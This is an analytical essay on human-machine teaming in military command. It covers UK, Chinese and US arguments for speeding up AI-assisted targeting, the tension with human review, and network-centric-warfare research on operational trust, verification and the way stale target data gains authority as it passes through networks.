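The UK Ministry of Defence's *Human-Machine Teaming* (Joint Concept Note 1/18, 2018) makes the fullest official case for such teams. It contains all four arguments, each of which depends on an assumption that could be false.

| Argument | What it assumes | What happens to the person |
|---|---|---|
| Speed over an adversary | Acting sooner gains more than the extra errors cost | Each human check becomes a delay |
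| More force from fewer people | Machines are cheap, and reliable enough to need little attention | One person has less time for each machine |
| Resilience when links fail | The machine can follow its instructions correctly alone | The person may be out of contact at the moment of decision |
| Human judgement over lethal force | People judge better, or must answer for the result, and have time to do so | The person stays |

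The Ministry of Defence expects automation to favour whichever side best combines people and machines. It thinks senior commanders will interfere less in small tactical actions, because those actions will happen too quickly for them to intervene. A surprise attack also cannot shock a machine into paralysis. But the ministry warns that fast systems can interact in ways nobody intended. Its example is the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading programs briefly wiped trillions of dollars off US share prices in under 36 minutes.

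The argument from numbers is partly about money. The Ministry of Defence cites a US ally that fired a $3 million Patriot missile at a $200 quadcopter. Commanders can also accept losses of cheap machines that they would never accept among soldiers. The US Air Force has a similar motive, since years of downsizing have left it too small for a war with China, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Crewed-Uncrewed Teaming* (2022). It hopes to make up the shortfall with uncrewed aircraft that fly with its fighters.

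Human attention limits how many machines one person can manage. In British trials in 2016, an operator could manage four or five systems if none needed concentrated attention. Other trials found that one person could control a swarm of 80 or more drones if it appeared as a single object. But controlling a swarm's movement is easier than judging what each drone has found. If every drone proposed one target an hour, an operator with four drones would have 15 minutes for each proposal, and an operator with 80 would have 45 seconds. According to the Ministry of Defence, when machines become less reliable, operators trust them less and work harder, so each operator can handle fewer.

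The resilience argument is that more capable drones would depend less on radio. A remotely piloted drone needs a constant link, which an enemy can jam. A more capable drone could receive one order, such as to watch an area, report enemy units and otherwise send only a status message every three days. Jamming would disrupt such a drone less, but its operators would also find it harder to correct.

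The Ministry of Defence argues for human judgement on the grounds that people are better than machines at understanding context and adapting to new situations. It gives the example of a soldier in a city who must decide whether the figure ahead is a combatant or a child who has picked up a gun. General James Rainey of the US Army went further in 2023. Judson reports that he said of ethical decisions in combat, "We're never going to offload that on a robot".

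Keeping people involved because they judge better is a different argument from keeping them involved because people should be responsible for the decision. The first argument weakens as machines improve. The Ministry of Defence accepts this, writing that some highly automated weapons might one day comply with the law of armed conflict better than people do, and that a state might then struggle to justify not using them. Rainey allows no such exception when he says "never". His position makes more sense as a claim about responsibility, which would hold even if the machine were more accurate.

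### Where the arguments conflict

As software speeds up the rest of the targeting process, human review takes up a larger share of the total time. Military historian Lacey (2026), in *Humanity's Last Order*, credits Maven with a fivefold increase in targeting speed and Anthropic's language model Claude with a further tenfold increase, or 50 times in all. If a hypothetical strike took ten hours to prepare, including a ten-minute review by an officer, making everything except the review 50 times faster would cut the total to about 22 minutes. The review would still take ten minutes, but its share of the total would rise from less than 2% to almost half, so anyone told to make the process faster would look there next.

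Resilience conflicts with judgement more abruptly. If a drone loses its link just as it finds a target, it can either hold fire, which gives up some of the resilience, or attack on earlier instructions, which rely on a judgement a person made before anyone saw the target.

The Ministry of Defence's answer is to vary the level of automation. People would assess the risk in each situation, give machines more freedom where it is low and take back control where it is high. Machines would have the larger role in simple areas that contain only combatants, and people would do more in crowded cities. This is sensible, and it probably resolves most of the conflict in cases such as defending a ship against missiles in open sea. But it depends on somebody noticing when a simple area has stopped being simple. The Ministry itself warns that automated systems often need help from a person who has not been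 following events, at moments of high stress.

It also warns of the less obvious danger that software may filter information so heavily that only one choice looks rational, creating "the illusion of a human made decision". The force would then still spend time waiting for a person to decide, but without the benefit of that person's judgement.

The Ministry of Defence limited its conclusions to "narrow" AI, which does one kind of task, and wrote that these conclusions would no longer hold as general AI approached. Language models now write software, analyse intelligence and draft plans, so much of the 2018 account of machines' weaknesses needs to be tested again. More recent British work includes *Decision-making* (Walker and Smeddle, 2024), one of five papers that the ministry's concepts centre released for a project on future command and control.

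### Chinese writing on intelligentized command

Robert Work described America's rivals as followers. The UK Ministry of Defence disagreed in a footnote, saying that Russia and China had announced similar programmes before the Third Offset. China's 2017 national AI plan called for AI to support military command decisions and wargaming, and its 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". Chinese officers use the word "intelligentization" for the spread of AI through weapons, logistics and command. They see it as the stage after "informatization", the Chinese counterpart of network-centric warfare.

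In *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), the American analyst Elsa Kania surveyed Chinese military writing on the subject. Some officers expected a "singularity" in war, a point at which combat becomes too fast for the human mind and commanders have to hand most decisions to machines. Others were interested in combining human and machine intelligence. These forecasts came from individual officers and researchers and do not show what the Chinese armed forces would do in a war, but they do show Chinese writers drawing the same conclusion from the speed of combat as English-language writers.

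China's reasons for human-machine teaming may differ from those of the United States more than its conclusions do. Since about 2015, its military press has complained of the "five incapables", meaning commanders who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intent, make decisions, deploy troops or handle the unexpected. Decision software might help such a force make up for its officers' weak judgement, whereas Work wanted it to exploit the strengths of human judgement. However, the Communist Party insists on controlling the army, which works against handing authority to machines. In November 2024, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

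Surveys don't reliably show which country will adopt such systems more readily. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) cites one in which 70% of Chinese respondents said they trusted AI, compared with 25% of Americans, and earlier research in which Americans had the most positive attitudes to robots. Neither result shows whether trust matches a machine's reliability.

### The National Academies' conditions

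An expert committee of the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, examined teaming for the Air Force Research Laboratory in *Human-AI Teaming* (2022). It argued that AI was too brittle to operate alone in complex and new situations, so people would have to manage it. But 30 years of research had shown that people monitor automation badly and let its suggestions bias them. The committee concluded that the military needed to design people and AI as a team, with the person generally in authority.

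The committee judged that a human-AI team would outperform both the person and the AI working alone only if people could understand and predict the AI, trust it appropriately, make accurate decisions based on its input, and control it in time. Vaccaro and colleagues later found that human-AI combinations did worse on average than the better of the two alone, which suggests that many designs did not meet these conditions.

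The committee also wrote that people are not "independent adjudicators" of an AI's recommendations, because the AI's accuracy affects their decisions. This weakens the common reassurance that a person approves what the AI recommends. The committee said that keeping people aware of events while they supervise fast systems "on the loop" would "require new breakthroughs".

The report set out 57 research objectives and called them "fundamental prerequisites" for safely introducing AI into critical operations. The committee expected the nearest to take one to five years and the most distant to take 10 to 15, which could mean waiting until 2037. US forces used AI at scale in the war with Iran only four years after the report. Either the committee asked for more than was needed, or the Pentagon went ahead without much of what its own advisers thought necessary.

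### How little research addressed trust

Konaev, Huang and Chahal, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examined whether the Pentagon was studying trust in the machines it wanted as partners. They looked for the word "trust" in descriptions of research projects in the 2020 budget documents of the Army, Navy, Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. It appeared in 18 of 789 research components related to autonomy (2.3%) and 11 of 287 related to AI (3.8%).

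Counting only the descriptions that use the word "trust" understates the effort. Konaev and colleagues point out that others mentioned reliability, transparency or explainability, which all relate to trust. But they argue that these are properties of a machine, while trust also depends on the person, the task and the surroundings. A design that produces suitable trust in one crew may not do so in another.

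In *Building trust in human-machine teams*, an article for the Brookings Institution, Konaev and Chahal of CSET give two reasons for the gap. Technology had outpaced research, most of which dealt with older automation such as autopilots. Trust is also hard to define and measure, so engineers preferred to "build trust into the system". For a driverless supply truck, that could mean letting soldiers ask what it would do at an obstacle. Such a feature is useful, but building it does not show whether tired soldiers under fire would use it or believe the answer.

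Researchers have since studied trust more. The National Academies devoted a chapter to it in 2022. In 2023 the Pentagon and Carnegie Mellon University set up a center to measure whether operators' trust in AI systems is calibrated. The Air Force's DASH trials of 2025 compared people planning with AI against people planning without it. These examples don't show how much the share of research on trust has risen since 2020. The Pentagon's latest targets concern how quickly it deploys AI.

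### US policy in 2025 and 2026

President Trump's Executive Order 14179 of January 2025 made it US policy to "sustain and enhance" American dominance in AI. On 9 January 2026, the Pentagon issued three memoranda on AI, data and innovation, which Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) summarizes for contractors. In the strategy memorandum, the Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Defense Department, expects AI to redefine warfare and aims to become an "AI-first" force.

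AFCEA, a defence technology association, lists the strategy's seven "pace-setting projects". They include the GenAI.mil chatbot portal, Swarm Forge and Agent Network, which develops AI agents for managing battles. "Speed wins; speed dominates," Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT team removes barriers to efficient AI development*. He gave the Pentagon's AI office 30 days to define measures of "deployment velocity", with reports at least monthly after that.

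Work wanted machines that would help people decide better and faster, but deployment velocity measures only how quickly software reaches users. Hegseth's memorandum also tells officials to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not fully do what its users intend. The argument from speed rests on this assumption. It may be right for office software, where mistakes are easy to reverse, but for targeting the Pentagon would need evidence about errors as well as delay.

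The emphasis on speed continued through 2026. In June Trump ordered the military and security agencies to adopt AI faster, according to *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026). *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'* (Peniston, 2026) reports that in September Hegseth announced plans for the command, which would be the military's 12th combatant command. An internal memo then set near-term deadlines for it, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026).

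Congress has moved partly in the other direction. In *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, a guide for the Pentagon's program managers, Courtney discusses the order to move at wartime speed alongside binding provisions of the 2026 defence act. A Senate panel approved further rules on AI and autonomous weapons in 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

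### Whether to use AI, command it or give it authority

A Pentagon poster in the style of Uncle Sam reads "I want YOU to use AI". The slogan implies that AI is a tool and that whoever uses it makes the decisions. Nichols, who wants commanders to treat AI agents as subordinates, objects that "use" is the wrong verb for software that pursues a mission while its commander cannot be reached.

Nichols's own evidence shows that agents differ greatly from human subordinates. In tests by METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in all six attempts at a robotics task that would take a human expert 30 hours. It failed twice at a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. An officer can usually assume that a sergeant who can do a hard job can also do an easy one, but that assumption is unsafe with an agent. Nichols would therefore qualify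 agents task by task and then watch how they perform when cut off from command.

Lacey takes the argument from speed to its conclusion, predicting that after 2030 AI will entirely control at least the decisive early battles and that any country that keeps people in or on the loop will lose. Commanders would therefore need to understand war more deeply than before, because their main contribution would be the intent they set in advance. The prediction depends on AI matching people at every cognitive task, which Lacey expects by 2035 at the latest, and on the AI understanding what the commander meant. Nelson's captains at Trafalgar could act without signals because they had discussed the plan with him at length and shared his profession, whereas a written intent given to software has to cover situations that nobody discussed.

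Until 2018 the British government defined autonomous weapons partly as systems "capable of understanding higher level intent and direction", and said it had no plans to develop lethal ones. Some officers now want agents with that ability. *Shifting definitions* (2018), by the campaign group Article 36, welcomed signs that the ministry was becoming more flexible about the definition.

US Army Cyber Command is trying a more gradual approach. Its head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October 2026 that a person was still in the loop for all of its AI agents' work (Ceder, 2026, *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium*). Staff watch agents do routine tasks, and a governance board decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised. Agents therefore gain authority for a task based on observed performance, which is close to what Nichols recommends. But Eubank also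 said that an agent could do in two days what had taken an analytics support officer six months. If another officer needs even a week to check the result, the check takes longer than the work, and the board will face pressure to drop the check.

Nichols and Lacey both rely on the commander's intent, but they disagree about what the commander can do once the fighting starts. Under Nichols's rule, commanders in the war Lacey describes would own the risk of decisions they had no time to see.

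## Operational trust in network-centric warfare

Commanders who delegate decisions to junior officers or computer programs depend on judgments they cannot observe. US officers were already arguing about this in the early 2000s, when theorists of network-centric warfare (NCW) promised decentralization and wanted lower-level units to coordinate themselves. *Operational Trust* (Blatt, 2004) pointed out that the military's own experiments with the new technology often centralized control and increased micromanagement instead. Major Nicole Blatt, an Air Force officer then studying at the Naval Postgraduate School, suspected that the two sides disagreed about how far anyone could trust the people and equipment on a network.

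### One network, two styles of command

Blatt's master's thesis, *Trust and Influence in the Information Age* (2004), describes a 2004 Air Force experiment in which one system combined data from several sensors to give the general in charge of air operations precise locations for urgent targets. A second system could broadcast those coordinates to every aircraft. Supporters of decentralization asked why the general still had to approve each target that already met preset criteria. One reason, according to Air Force doctrine, was that a senior commander might want to control a strike's strategic effects, even if doing so reduced tactical efficiency.

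*The Network Centric Warrior* (Warne, Ali and colleagues, 2004), a review for Australia's defence department, cites the war in Afghanistan as an example of centralized command. General Tommy Franks or senior staff at headquarters in Florida often approved or refused individual strikes. *Filtering and Trust as Tools for the Operational Commander* (Davis, 2006) compares Franks's command post during the 2003 invasion of Iraq with General Eisenhower's position in 1944. Eisenhower watched the last plane leave for Normandy, drove back to headquarters and went to bed, whereas Franks could reach the president within seconds by voice or video. Davis, an Air Force officer at the Naval War College, warned that when senior officers can see everything, decisions move up the chain of command and junior officers start waiting for instructions.

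Blatt thought centralization would pass. The thesis describes military organization as following computing, from the mainframes and central command of the 1970s to the internet and dispersed decisions of the 2000s. Blatt saw the armed forces of 2004 as "stuck in the nineties", when local networks connected through a few central points, and suggested three possible causes: cuts in military research, a smaller force with fewer innovators, and a culture built on obedience. But this account treats any evidence of centralization as a delay, so it is hard to see what could count against it.

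### Trust as a bet

Blatt defines trust as a bet that entities you cannot control will act predictably and in a way that favours your cause. The idea of a bet comes from the sociologist Piotr Sztompka. Someone with complete control does not need to bet, and so does not need to trust. The outcome must also be welcome. For example, Blatt has a sister who is always late, and could bet money that she will be late again, but would not call that trust.

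According to Blatt, only a person can trust, but the object of trust can be almost anything, including a radio, a piece of information or democracy. The thesis changes the wording slightly, requiring the trusted entity to "meet expectations" instead of acting predictably. This suits complex equipment better because a pilot doesn't need to predict everything a data link will do, only that the target will be where the screen shows it.

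Operational trust is the trust "required from every person and earned from every entity to accomplish an endeavor". Blatt illustrates it with a commuter who depends on her brakes, the traffic lights and other drivers. She could avoid trusting them by staying at home, but she would lose her job. Blatt wanted a realistic alternative to telling everyone in a force to trust one another more, since nobody can order people to trust.

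A mission may require a pilot to use a report from a stranger who has not earned the pilot's trust. Strictly, the mission requires reliance rather than trust, because the pilot can use the report while doubting it. Blatt makes a similar distinction between blind trust, which is like backing a horse for the colour of its jersey, and reasoned trust, which is like backing it after studying its record. An operation can force people to rely on each other, but they need evidence to have reasoned trust.

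### Thud and the missile site

Blatt turns the definition into three steps: deciding whether to trust at all, assessing what is at stake, and improving the odds. The worked example follows an invented F-16 pilot, "Thud", who leads a flight of four aircraft. Thud and his wingman must destroy a mobile surface-to-air missile site so that the other two can support Army teams on the ground.

At the first step, Thud asks how much others depend on him, whose help he needs and whether he has alternatives. The Army teams may die without air support, so the task matters. Thud would risk being shot down if he looked for the site himself, so he needs radar aircraft, satellites and analysts to locate it. He also needs his wingman, who carries the missiles that suppress the site's radar while Thud gets close enough to bomb it. The data link that puts the target on his screen is less essential, because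 a controller could read him the coordinates by radio. This is slower, though, and the less he practises it, the more he depends on the link.

At the second step, Thud weighs how bad a failure would be against how likely it is. If the link fails, the delay could let the missile site fire first or leave him too low on fuel to attack. Wrong data would be worse because he might not notice it, and so would missing data, such as a screen that showed the missile site but not a special forces team already there to destroy it. As for likelihood, Thud has trained with his wingman for months, but he has never met the controller, who is probably a young airman with little experience. The network is also new and may still have faults.

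The thesis sets out the result as a matrix, in which red is the highest risk.

| Chance that trust is misplaced | If the harm is minor | If the harm is major | If the harm is catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly unlikely | Green | Green | Yellow |
| Not likely | Green | Yellow | Red |
| Likely | Green | Yellow | Red |
| Highly likely | Yellow | Red | Red |

Blatt describes the matrix as multiplying severity by probability, but it only ranks them. Multiplying them would require a common scale for a late attack and a bomb on friendly soldiers. The matrix also gives no figure for "highly unlikely". A chance of one in a thousand may seem small enough to one pilot, but an air force that flies 2,000 such attacks should expect to hit its own side twice. The matrix covers only the danger of misplaced trust. Thud's refusal to attack could also kill people by leaving the Army teams without support.

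### Improving the odds

The third step lists six factors that help a person make a better prediction. Four of them also work for machines.

Situation awareness helps Thud notice data that does not fit. If his screen shows a hostile aircraft exactly where he is flying, he can work out that the network has mislabelled him. But bad data also damages his awareness. The positions on his screen may be several minutes old, with nothing to indicate their age, and a truck moving at 40 km/h covers more than a kilometre in two minutes.

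Verification means checking a report against another source. Thud can check the coordinates by pointing his radar or targeting camera at them. An operations centre can compare data from many sensors, but if it sends him only its conclusion, he cannot see the evidence behind it. Blatt thought this a serious problem for self-synchronization, in which the people dropping the bombs have to judge the data themselves.

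People learn from experience how a wingman or a radio behaves under pressure, and when they lack that experience they can rely on reputation. An Army controller who has worked well with Thud's squadron may extend some trust to a member he has never met. But squadrons rarely trained with the controllers who would direct them in war. According to the thesis, many pilots' only contact with an air operations centre before a deployment was a large exercise that their squadron attended less than once a year. If machines work in similar conditions, reputation may transfer better between them than between people, because two copies of a program are more alike than two pilots.

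Control reduces the risk of trusting a person or machine. Thud directs his wingman, and a machine's design determines how much its user can direct it. Blatt gives the example of a survival radio with very few switches. The simple design limits what a downed pilot can do with the radio, but rescuers know that nobody has changed the frequency.

Two of the six factors, a common objective and the prospect of future dealings, can support trust only in a person. Thud's wingman wants the same result as Thud and will fly with him again, perhaps with their roles reversed. Blatt illustrates the effect of future dealings with a customer who tips at a local café, where the waitress will remember him, but might not at a truck stop he will never revisit. A data link has no stake in the mission or in future dealings with Thud. Blatt nonetheless says that a faulty link "defects", a term from Robert Axelrod's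 work on repeated games, in which players choose whether to cooperate. The threat of retaliation may improve the work of the company that built the link, but it has no effect on the link itself. Thud therefore needs more evidence from the other four factors to justify the same degree of trust in a machine as in a person.

The list varies between versions. The thesis has seven factors because it separates reputation from experience. Blatt's 2005 briefing, also titled *Trust and Influence in the Information Age*, has nine because it also divides verification into checks during and after an event, and adds clear rules and roles. Blatt did not test how much any factor matters.

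The strongest example in the thesis is a team that hunted for Scud missiles in western Iraq in 2003. Pilots, special forces, intelligence staff and communications experts met in the United States before the war to design their procedures and network and train together. Under the agreed rules, a pilot who found a Scud about to launch could attack without asking anyone. Blatt reports that no Scuds were launched and that no data-linked aircraft hit friendly troops. The first result is poor evidence of the team's success, since US investigators later found no sign that Iraq still had any Scuds. The second is more encouraging, but the team was hand-picked and had months to prepare, advantages that most units on a network will not have.

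### Five links and one check

Among the questions that Blatt wants Thud to ask is how many steps have to go right before a report reaches him. Suppose there are five: a sensor detects the missile site, an analyst identifies it, the operations centre combines the reports, a controller assigns the target, and the data link displays it. If each step is right 98% of the time, errors are independent and no later step corrects an earlier one, the chance that the report arrives correct is

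0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98 ≈ 0.90.

Each link looks excellent, yet almost one report in ten is wrong. With ten such links it would be nearly one in five.

Suppose Thud now checks every report with his own targeting camera, and the check catches 90% of wrong reports but also rejects 5% of correct ones, for example because of cloud or camouflage. These figures are invented to illustrate the benefit and drawback of checking.

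| Out of 1,000 reports | Correct | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arriving in the cockpit | 904 | 96 | 9.6% |
| Accepted after the check | 859 | 10 | 1.1% |
| Rejected after the check | 45 | 86 | 66% |

One check by the person at the end of the chain cuts the share of wrong targets from about one in ten to about one in ninety. To match this without the check, engineers would have to make every link right about 99.8% of the time, which means removing roughly nine-tenths of the errors at each step. However, the check also means that Thud leaves 45 real missile sites alone, at least until someone confirms them.

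The benefit depends on whether the check is independent. If half of the wrong reports would also fool the camera, perhaps because a decoy looks real to every sensor, about 53 wrong reports get through, and the share of accepted reports that are wrong falls only to 5.8%. Calling the controller to confirm the coordinates may help even less if the controller reads them from the same screen. In Iraq in 2003, Blatt saw a pilot check a target by voice and with the aircraft's own sensors, and so avoid bombing friendly troops.

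### What the check demands of people

Research on operators complicates Blatt's advice, because a check also takes time and attention. Cummings and colleagues list ten problems for people who supervise automated systems on a network: information overload, choosing the level of automation, automation that adapts to workload, coordinating dispersed teams, complexity, biased decisions, dividing attention, supervising other operators, trust and reliability, and accountability.

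Attention was already a problem in 2003, when US Navy ships in the Iraq war communicated largely by instant messaging. Messages arrived quickly, but commanders struggled to pick out the important ones. Operators who expect better information in a minute must also decide whether to wait for it, and more information is always arriving on a network. Cummings and colleagues call the point at which a person settles for the available information a "stopping rule", and they wanted more research on how people choose it under pressure.

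Their discussion of supervisors bears on Blatt's puzzle. Someone watching operators at screens sees typing and button-pushing, and cannot easily tell whether they have understood the situation. To judge their work, the supervisor may need the information that all of them have, and so becomes overloaded sooner than they do. A general who uses the network to oversee every strike is in the same position. Micromanagement may therefore add a link to the chain without providing a good check on the operators' work.

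Cummings and colleagues describe a survey of US Air Force and Air National Guard pilots about drones as wingmen. Most did not want drones near friendly ground troops. An A-10 pilot said a drone could never replace a human wingman, because wingmen trained, worked and fought together. This answer fits Blatt's list well, since it appeals to experience and a common cause, but it does not show that drones would perform badly. Soldiers in Afghanistan also underused ground robots because they distrusted them, and without use the robots could not build the record that might change the soldiers' minds.

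A commander can alter accountability more easily. People feel less responsible when they work in a group, and Cummings and colleagues suspect that people can also share the blame with a computer, as if it were another member. They cite a flight simulator experiment in which participants who had to justify their decisions performed better overall and made fewer errors of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of searching for evidence oneself. Blatt wanted the source of any information on a network to be traceable, partly for the same reason.

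### Sharing information and interpreting it

While Blatt's pilot has to decide whether to believe information, Warne and colleagues were more concerned with whether people would share it. They define trust as expecting good treatment from others while being vulnerable to them. Staff tend to withhold information when they fear that another unit will misuse it, and better radios do not remove that fear.

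More information can even make a disagreement worse. In the 1991 Gulf War, Air Force commanders had extensive data on possible targets and favoured those that suited their plan to win from the air, ranking Army and Marine requests lower. The Army complained to the Pentagon, and the Marines eventually took back control of their own aircraft. Everyone wanted to defeat Iraq, so they had the common objective in Blatt's list, but it was too general to settle which targets to bomb first.

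Warne and colleagues also doubted that a common picture produces a common understanding, because people interpret the same display differently. The overall picture can be unreliable even when each message is accurate. In 1912, amateur radio operators mixed messages from the sinking *Titanic* with other traffic, and people ashore concluded that the ship was heading safely for the coast. An enemy can exploit this weakness without falsifying anything, because operators who merely suspect tampering with the network may start to doubt accurate reports too.

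Warne and colleagues based their work mainly on published research, much of it about businesses, and did not test these claims on soldiers. They listed the causes of trust among their priorities for further study. Davis, writing two years later, adopted Blatt's definition for relations between people and added "technical trust", the degree to which a commander and staff believe what the network gives them. Franks managed this kind of trust by keeping friendly and enemy positions on separate displays, to remind himself that the friendly positions were nearly live and the enemy ones were old.

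### The case against the network

*A Dialectic for Network Centric Warfare*, by the Australian defence scientists Lambert and Scholz, is the most systematic attempt to answer both the doctrine's believers and its sceptics. Lambert and Scholz describe the doctrine's promises of better networks, shared awareness, self-synchronization and more effective missions as dreams of omnipresence, omniscience, empowerment and omnipotence.

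Experiments with command teams at the University of Melbourne give reason to doubt the promise of better networks. More detailed information could overload people without their noticing. When people learned that a source was only partly reliable, they could also pay too little attention to the good information it gave them. Telling operators about a machine's errors may therefore not be enough to calibrate their trust.

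Lambert and Scholz object to the common picture because it spreads mistakes along with facts. They compare it to the Irish potato famine, in which one disease ruined a food supply that depended on a single crop. Suppose one tracker detects an aircraft and another, which has lost it, reports empty sky. A system that allows only a single consistent picture must select one report, and if it selects the wrong one, every user receives the same error. Two headquarters that appear to confirm each other may then be repeating one mistake. Lambert and Scholz would rather keep the disagreement visible.

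They also defend hierarchy. If each leader has ten subordinates, an order reaches 1,000 people at the bottom in three steps, and the whole organization of 1,111 people needs only 1,110 links. Connecting every pair would take more than 600,000. But a message can go wrong or wait for approval at each step, so hierarchy reduces the number of links but risks the delays and errors that Blatt wanted to avoid.

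Giffin and Reid went further, arguing that NCW rested on a mistaken theory of knowledge, in which enough observed facts add up to understanding. Lambert and Scholz replied that the doctrine does not need this theory, and that Giffin and Reid's own standard, Karl Popper's method of trying to refute ideas, explains little about where useful ideas come from. This reply may defend NCW as philosophy, but it does not help a commander whose screen accurately shows every enemy tank but gives no hint of what the enemy intends.

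Milan Vego, a professor at the Naval War College, argued in *Net-Centric Is Not Decisive* (2003) that networking helps with tactics but does not win wars. He argued in *Operational Command and Control in the Information Age* (2004) that better communications had encouraged excessive centralization. The defence analyst Alfred Kaufman argued in *Curbing Innovation* (2004) that command technology would limit the freedom it was supposed to create. A force that builds its methods around a network has to fight in ways the network supports.

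In 2008, General James Mattis intervened with more official weight. He then led Joint Forces Command, where Blatt had worked in 2005, and ordered it to stop using the terms and concepts of effects-based operations, a related doctrine that treated the enemy as a system and tried to plan backwards from the desired effects on it. Mattis objected that the doctrine required impossible knowledge of the enemy, ignored human unpredictability and led headquarters to micromanage. He and Blatt agreed about micromanagement, but his order did not ban networks.

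Defenders had several replies. In *Effects-Based Operations: Combat Proven* (2009), Air Force officers Carpenter and Andrews answered Mattis that commanders had used the approach successfully and that overcomplicated versions of it were at fault. Alberts and colleagues had expected the doctrine to take decades to work out. Lambert and Scholz used an invented board game in which a side secures a draw by coordinating its fighter and bomber but would lose by sending them on separate missions. Supporters could also point to the quick defeat of Iraq's army in 2003, though Warne and colleagues advised caution about wars in which only one side had a modern network.

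The critics had the stronger argument about trust, because the doctrine listed it as a condition for self-synchronization but did not explain how a force would obtain it. Blatt wrote the papers because of that gap. The defenders have largely won the argument that connection itself is valuable, and few officers today would argue for sharing less data on friendly positions.

### From NCW to joint all-domain command and control

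Later research explained Blatt's puzzle more clearly than the idea of a lag behind technology did. In its *C2 Maturity Model* (2010), a NATO research group distinguished between who has the right to decide, who interacts with whom, and who has the information. A network directly changes the last two. It can show every pilot what the general sees, or show the general what every pilot sees, without changing who has the right to decide. The group ranked approaches to command and control from "conflicted" to "edge", but held that the best choice depends on the situation.

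Researchers also began to run experiments. In ELICIT, a computer game sponsored by the Pentagon's command and control research program, 17 players receive fragments of information and try to work out the who, what, where and when of a fictional attack. Researchers can arrange the players as a hierarchy or let everyone share freely. The T in the name stands for trust, but some clues in the basic game are irrelevant rather than false, so it tests sharing and combining information more than spotting a false report from a respectable source.

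The Pentagon's current version of the networked force is joint all-domain command and control, which is meant to connect sensors and weapons across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. Its 2022 strategy describes the work as "sense, make sense, act", a sequence close to Boyd's loop, and relies on AI for much of the "make sense" step. Air Force doctrine had moved part of the way towards Blatt's position in 2021, when it replaced "centralized control" with "centralized command, distributed control" so that dispersed units could keep fighting if an enemy cut them off from headquarters.

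In these programs, "trust" now mostly refers to network security. Under the Pentagon's "zero trust" policy, computers must keep verifying every user and device on a network instead of assuming that anything inside it is safe. This makes it harder for an enemy to impersonate the controller who sends Thud a target, but it does not stop a genuine controller from sending the wrong target.

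## How wrong data gains authority as it passes through a military network

A genuine controller can unknowingly send a pilot the wrong target, because the controller rarely made the observation behind it. Someone else recorded it, perhaps years earlier, and several people and programs have passed it on since. The provenance of a piece of data is the record of its origin, its age and every change made to it. If that record is lost in transit, the pilot sees a precise position from a trusted sender and cannot tell that the information is old or doubtful.

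### How a record loses its history

In an invented example, an analyst in 2016 studies a satellite photograph, sees army trucks outside a warehouse and enters the building in a database as a probable supply depot. Two years later the army leaves and a furniture maker moves in, but nobody updates the entry. In 2026 a planning program copies the coordinates and the word "depot" into a target list that has no column for "probable" or for the date of the photograph. A headquarters computer forwards the list to aircraft under the headquarters' name and that day's date. To the pilot, the entry looks like a new report of a military target, located to within a few metres, from a source that is nearly always right.

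The analyst's judgment was sound in 2016, and every computer worked as intended. But the photograph, the entry and the message each had a date, and the pilot received only the message's date. The exact coordinates may also make the whole report look more certain, although they show only where the building is, not what it is for.

A target list can become less accurate through age alone. Suppose one military site in 200 passes into civilian use each year. The share of records still correct after t years is then 0.995^t, or about 95% after ten years, so a list of 1,000 targets last checked ten years ago would contain about 49 civilian sites. If analysts rechecked every site once a year and caught every change, the list would never contain more than about five.

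Intelligence staffs have long had a partial remedy in the Admiralty code, which NATO forces use. An analyst gives each report a letter from A to F for the reliability of its source and a number from 1 to 6 for the credibility of its content. A report marked A5 is an improbable claim from a very reliable source. In practice, people tend to merge the two judgments. In a US Army study from 1968, Baker, McKendry and Mace found that most ratings were matching pairs such as B2, which suggests that officers judged claims by the source's reputation.

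Leaving provenance out of a message makes it harder to check, but engineers and intelligence agencies often have good reasons for doing so. Cockpit screens are small, and many military radio links are slow. Agencies hide the origin of a report to protect an informant or a secret sensor. Software that merges several sightings into one symbol saves the user from sorting them.

When reports lack a record of their origin, copies of one mistake can also look like confirmation, as Lambert and Scholz warned. Suppose a commander thinks there is a 50% chance that a building is a depot, then receives a report that would be nine times as likely if the building were a depot than if it were not. The probability rises to 90%. A second, independent report of the same quality raises it to almost 99%. If the second report only repeats the first, the probability stays at 90%. A commander who cannot see that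 both reports came from the same photograph will think the chance of error is about one in 80 when it is one in ten.

### The restarted computer in Iraq, 2003

Blatt witnessed such a failure during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. When a computer far from the fighting restarted, it opened its transmit filters, which control what a computer sends to the rest of the network, and began sending the position of a target that US forces had destroyed days earlier. An American special forces team was now working in the area.

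The message passed from machine to machine until it reached an air control squadron, whose equipment broadcast it automatically. From then on, Blatt writes, the information "took on the reputation" of the squadron. A fighter pilot received a report of a hostile target from an authoritative source, and nothing showed that it had started as a leftover file on another computer.

The pilot's screen also correctly showed the positions of friendly troops. The pilot noticed that friendly and hostile symbols overlapped, asked by radio which were right, and then checked the location with the aircraft's own sensors. There was no attack. Blatt credits the pilot's experience, situational awareness, and low opinion of the data link, which was new and had shown faults before.

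The check worked, but it depended on luck as well as skill. The pilot could see the contradiction because the friendly positions had reached the cockpit correctly. If the special forces team had carried no transmitter, or its signal had failed, the screen would have shown only a plausible target. Blatt thought a less alert pilot might have attacked, given how urgent such targets are.

Simple engineering might have stopped the message earlier, such as putting an expiry time on target data or keeping a restarted computer's filters closed until an operator opened them. Blatt wanted pilots to be able to trace a source in flight, not just investigators afterwards. Blatt also asked whether the pilot, the squadron named on the data, or the designers of the computers would have been accountable for the deaths. The story is one officer's account and omits the date and the units, but each step in it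 is an ordinary computer fault.

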